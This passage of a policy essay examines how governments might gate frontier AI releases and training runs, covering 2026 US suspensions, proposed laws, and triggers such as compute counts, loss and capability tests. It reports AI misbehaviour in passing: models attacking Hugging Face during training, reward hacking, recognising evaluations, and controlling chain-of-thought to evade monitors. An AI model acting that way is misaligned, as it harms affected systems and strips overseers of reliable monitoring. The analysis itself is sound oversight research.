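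Clayton has said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Mandatory reporting would give the government a power to be informed, as the state laws already do, but it would not settle who may stop a release. Clayton also said he did not want to hold developers back.

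### Whether a clumsy gate was better than none

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan while working at the White House, made the fullest case against the June restrictions. His Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, opens with a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's views, officially or unofficially. The notice suggests a tie to OpenAI, which was then waiting for permission to sell GPT-5.6 more widely, so Ball may have had an interest in the outcome. Readers can still check his main claims against events.

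When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that the voluntary scheme would really be a licensing system, and he thought the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved him right. Unlike in a normal licensing system, he wrote, nobody knew the requirements, not even the officials applying them. He expected the officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard that reassured them, and he doubted they could write a good one soon because so few of them had experience with frontier AI.

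That prediction was too pessimistic. Commerce let Fable 5 back on sale within days of the essay, a month before the framework was finished. But the process supports Ball's complaint about the missing criteria. Anthropic regained access through two weeks of intense daily talks with the government, and another company could not tell from the published record what it would have to do to get the same result.

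Ball also thought the delays were more expensive than they looked. A developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts 120 days, a 19-day suspension uses up nearly a sixth of it. Anthropic probably lost less than that, since its other models stayed on sale. Ball worried more about the effect on investment if the pattern continued, because companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, not to 100 approved American customers. He also argued that developers need many real users to improve their safeguards, and that it would be dangerous for only the government and a few powerful companies to have the best models.

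The usual reply to such complaints is that early, clumsy oversight is better than none. BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, was proud of the speed, saying the department had protected American security "in just two weeks". It could also be argued that the department had no better tool. Just Security, though critical of the order, said Commerce might have no choice but to send private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. Officials can also restore a model they wrongly suspended, but they can't undo a successful attack on a power grid.

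This is a good argument for a short suspension while experts check an alarming report, but a weaker one for 18 days of controls. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could probably have tested that claim within days. The order also did some harm to security, because organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost it for two weeks.

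Ball himself agreed that the administration was right to worry about catastrophic risks. He blamed officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year playing those risks down, which left the government without a plan or enough experts when the risks became urgent. He concluded that the industry needed clear and predictable rules, not that the government should stay out. Anthropic took a similar view even on the night it lost its models. It called the order a misunderstanding and disputed that Fable 5 was unsafe, but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

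### Which faults a better law could fix

Thin staffing was a fault of this particular gatekeeper. Ball wrote that CAISI's employees had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not talk to other agencies. With more money and stable leadership, CAISI could have been the first place Lutnick went for advice when Amazon's report arrived. Instead, the government tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, then restricted the model three days after it without publicly explaining what had changed.

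Any system would need some secrecy, since testers have to keep their questions private and a published jailbreak would help attackers. But the government also chose to withhold who makes the decision, roughly what level of danger triggers it, how long a review may take and how a company can get a restriction lifted, all of which it could have revealed safely.

Without a statute on AI, Commerce had to use a law that distinguishes people by nationality. That law was poorly suited to a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. This is also why people who used Fable 5 to write essays lost access to it over a concern about one hacking technique. A law written for frontier models could have let an official demand a better classifier within a week, or restrict only the model's cybersecurity functions, while everyone else kept using it.

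The lack of a quick appeal made the other faults worse. Legion LegalTech could sue, but few lawsuits finish in 18 days. Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order, so it had a strong reason to promise whatever would end the dispute. The fast judicial review in Anthropic's own framework would have given it an alternative.

Even a well-designed agency would face other problems. It would often depend on tips from companies that compete with the developer, as Amazon does with Anthropic, so it would need to verify the tips quickly. It would also have to decide how many jailbreaks to tolerate, because no developer can yet prevent all of them. Anthropic warned that a standard strict enough to justify recalling Fable 5 over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. An American agency would also make decisions for people abroad who have no vote on them.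 European officials complained in June about depending on the US government for access to the models.

A law could reduce the danger of political favoritism but not remove it. The Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make that less likely, though they were milder and OpenAI had time to negotiate them before launch. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflected the models, the timing or the administration's opinion of the two companies.

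The proposed laws would have handled the Amazon report differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have suspended Fable 5 for up to 45 days, longer than he did, but only if he found an imminent catastrophic risk, and normally only after giving Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. The agency proposed in Anthropic's framework might have been unable to act, because Amazon was neither the developer nor its appointed evaluator. That would have been the right result if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believed. If Amazon had found a serious one, the agency would have needed a new finding from the evaluator or emergency powers, which Anthropic lists only as an option for Congress.

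## Whether the gate belongs at release or earlier, and what should trigger it

In June 2026 the US government intervened just before or just after a release. By then a developer may already have a better model internally. Charts that Anthropic published on 4 December show three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A review triggered by release would not have covered any of the three.

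### What can happen before release

A model can be stolen before it is released. Anthropic notes in its June framework that even a model that is safe to deploy is unsafe if someone can steal it. A thief who copied Heron's parameters would escape the developer's safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model does.

A model can also do harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Reinforcement learning is especially risky because the model tries many actions, often with real tools. OpenAI warns that deception and cheating for reward become more dangerous as models learn to carry out cyberattacks.

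AI research is the hardest case for a release gate, because the model has its effect without leaving the company. If Heron's developer used Heron to build a much stronger successor and never released Heron, no release test would apply to Heron. OpenAI partly accepted this in its June blueprint, which added periodic outside assessments because, it wrote, evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough of how abilities develop.

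### What an earlier gate would cost

A gatekeeper who approves training runs has to learn how large the model will be, what data it will be trained on and which new methods the developer will use. These are companies' most closely guarded secrets. Under Anthropic's framework, even an evaluator of a finished model may not disclose its architecture, cost or size.

An early gate would also slow research that never leads to a product. OpenAI's controls after the Hugging Face attack delayed safety and alignment work too, so the company moved that work to its new secure systems first. An outside gatekeeper would also need to prioritize safety work, or it could delay the research that makes later models safer.

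The most serious difficulty with deciding before training is that nobody knows what the model will be able to do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the company had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year when, after one upgrade, a model began to produce groundbreaking results. He says it had not been at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at that point. An official who had to decide before training whether Heron would be able to break into a water utility would mostly be guessing. This is a good reason not to demand proof that a future model will be harmless, but it also means the developer should be ready for abilities it did not expect.

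### Safety cases before training

Constantin reports that Altman presented OpenAI's safety cases for large training runs as going beyond the companies' older policies, which he said did not cover development. OpenAI's own first framework partly covered it, however. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, it called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training compute (the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in method) doubled. The 2025 version also provides for tests during development. But such tests can find a danger only once it exists, whereas in a safety case the company has to explain beforehand how it would contain the danger.

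A safety case for a training run can't include tests of the model, because the model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier models and from the safeguards around the run. OpenAI's account of its August delay gives the best indication of what this involves. Before starting its largest planned run, the company did smaller ones to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. A safety case for Heron would therefore need to show that the model could not reach the internet from its training environment, that its rewards would not teach it to cheat, and that staff would notice misconduct in time to stop the run.

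OpenAI's new monitoring system suggests how quickly a developer might be able to intervene. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Responding within an hour would be much faster than in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took more than a week to discover. The system also acts as a safety gate during the run, which makes safety less dependent on predicting the model's abilities.

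Approval is the weaker part. If safety cases for training follow the route that OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out for other safeguards, the company's leaders will make the final decision on runs they planned and paid for. As a partial remedy, Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to red-team safety cases (deliberately search them for flaws) by the time anyone first uses the model. That deadline would fall before most internal use but could still fall after training.

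### How far each scheme reaches

The companies' own rules and the laws they propose reach back to different stages.

| | Own rule on training | Own rule on internal use | What its proposed law could stop before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety case before a large run; halt at Critical capability | Alignment test before wider use | Nothing in the June blueprint |
| Anthropic | Must delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | 14-day wait before use in capability research | June: unclear. November: use of a new model in capability research for 60 to 90 days |
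| Google DeepMind | Adequate security once a model crosses a threshold | Approval for high-risk use at higher thresholds | Nothing, unless Hassabis's body coordinated a slowdown |

OpenAI's own practice extends furthest into training, but its June blueprint would let only the developer stop a training run. Anthropic's November proposal extends furthest into internal use. Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which provides for monitoring during training but leaves it to each company to act on the results.

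Outsiders would find many of these early commitments hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run it postponed, or will see the run begin. The author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A duty to notify a regulator of a planned run would provide similar assurance about the dates, even when a company isn't selling shares.

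### Counting operations

Any early gate needs a trigger, a measurement that determines which models need approval. Most laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training, because a developer can calculate it before the run begins. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* relays an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip performed 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 95 days of training (about 8.2 million seconds) would take 25,000 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 million, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below California's of 10²⁶.

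Many of the most capable models of 2026 are also below California's line, though they are far stronger than GPT-4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish published the same figure that day and said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

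backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California's act counts that too, so the two numbers are comparable. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside the act's definition of a frontier model, so it does not require a release report for them, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The Mythos and Fable models may be exceptions, as another user guessed in a reply to backslashN that they had used more.

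The EU's threshold covers more models, but it also covers some that are no longer close to the frontier, such as GPT-4. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold that are just as capable, so that fewer of them are missed. A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If a new technique halves the computing power Heron needs, its planned training run drops from 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is below California's threshold, though Heron is no less able to break into a water utility.

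David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objects that Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too low and would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that his estimate was at least ten times too high for most of its 2026 models. The proposal would exempt companies with little revenue and research spending, whatever they trained. McCandlish, of Anthropic, expects the lower threshold to affect his company more than most rivals because he thinks it trains models more efficiently.

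The disclosure is a bigger problem for international agreements. BackslashN points out that many treaty plans rely on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train a dangerous model. If good methods keep reducing the cluster size required, inspectors will have to monitor many more sites.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed using a model's loss after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. GPT-3.5 had an average loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. The model that began to solve open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

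Pachocki wants developers to accept common limits based on this and other measurements. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Loss is attractive as a trigger because developers can track it during a run, so a limit could stop the run before anyone discovered the new abilities by accident. Pachocki did not propose a figure or a date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

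Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses, but he used OpenAI's models to argue that a limit on loss alone would fail. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report his figures. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
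|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning made o3 much more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in between.

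A developer could also easily game a limit on loss by making its model look worse. It could choose a harder set of test documents, or pretrain less and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about the shift to reinforcement learning because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue its score even when that conflicts with what its developers want. In Anthropic's recent tests, the models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behavior, though he cautions that they may also be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

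Companies are also hard to compare, since each measures loss on its own data, which for OpenAI is its internal code. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and the omission of reinforcement learning, so he and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how much a limit can depend on them. Kaplan says loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A very low loss could therefore be a good reason to stop and examine the model, but a high loss should not exempt a model from testing.

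### Testing what the model can do

Kaplan would add a capability score taken after training, and direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. Such tests measure the danger more directly than operations or loss do. But they require a model to test, so they can be used to decide whether a run should continue or whether staff may use the result, but not whether the run should begin.

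Capability tests are also becoming less precise as models improve. METR measures the length of the programming tasks that a model can complete, in hours of human work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest problems. If a law required approval at 10 hours, the developer could use the lower end of the range to argue that the model didn't need approval, and the regulator could use the estimate from the same test to argue that it did.

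A developer can also get a low score by using too little computing in its tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that long tasks need more computing, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first and can make a model seem less capable than it is. A law would have to specify how much effort the tester must make as well as the score.

A model may distort the result of its own evaluation. Pachocki expects more capable models to recognize evaluations more often and the main methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable. Kaplan reports that Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many monitors read. He still thinks stronger monitors can catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test.

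Even a clear result may not lead to a halt if the company also sets the threshold. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, its developer will move the line or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their rules missed. A threshold in law would prevent developers from moving or ignoring the line, but acting on a danger the rules missed depends on leaving someone free to use judgment.

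### Measuring AI's share in AI research

Recursive self-improvement needs its own measure, because the danger depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September it published three sets of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

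The first measure is the share of research and development that AI performs. Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work since August and taken some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Tech Trenches puts the February figure for work that Claude led at under 1%. A rise that fast is informative even if the exact number is debatable. But the company decides what counts as leading. If a legal limit applied at 30%, a developer could stay under it by having engineers briefly approve each step and reclassifying the work as assistance.

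The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time and so be only about 1.35 times as fast. Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate was higher, a twofold speed-up, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Claude's help with work that people still lead could account for much of the difference.

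Anthropic's second set of figures concerns oversight. Its monitoring systems blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, or about one in 47,000. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot, so the rate would make a poor trigger without independent tests of the monitors. In the third set, safety work received 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July. A company could raise that share by relabeling projects.

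METR's estimate of the overall speed-up comes closest to what a regulator would want to know, but it is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's own policy could require it to delay if AI-driven research produced a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already, but METR's range includes values well below two. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* likewise noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

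Outsiders can measure part of the effect without company secrets. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR calls the $2,500 estimate very uncertain, and a single contest can't represent all AI research. The method also can't give an early warning about an internal model unless the developer lets someone test it.

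Pachocki has a deeper objection to measuring AI's share of the research. Simple insights in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks an AI could find many of them in quick succession as soon as 2027. A model that did only a small part of the research could then transform pretraining before its share rose enough to give warning. Loss would show the improvement sooner, at least if it came through pretraining.

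Each trigger misses something, so a sensible law would attach different powers to different triggers. A count of operations is crude but available in advance, so it could determine who must notify a regulator before training. After a sharp fall in loss or rise in test scores, the developer could be required to let outside testers in before wider internal use. An order to stop a run needs stronger evidence, and Kaplan's own plan relies on embedded evaluators to check figures for models that nobody else can see. If the evaluators reported a speed-up of somewhere between 1.3 and 3, someone would still have to decide whether that was enough to stop the run.
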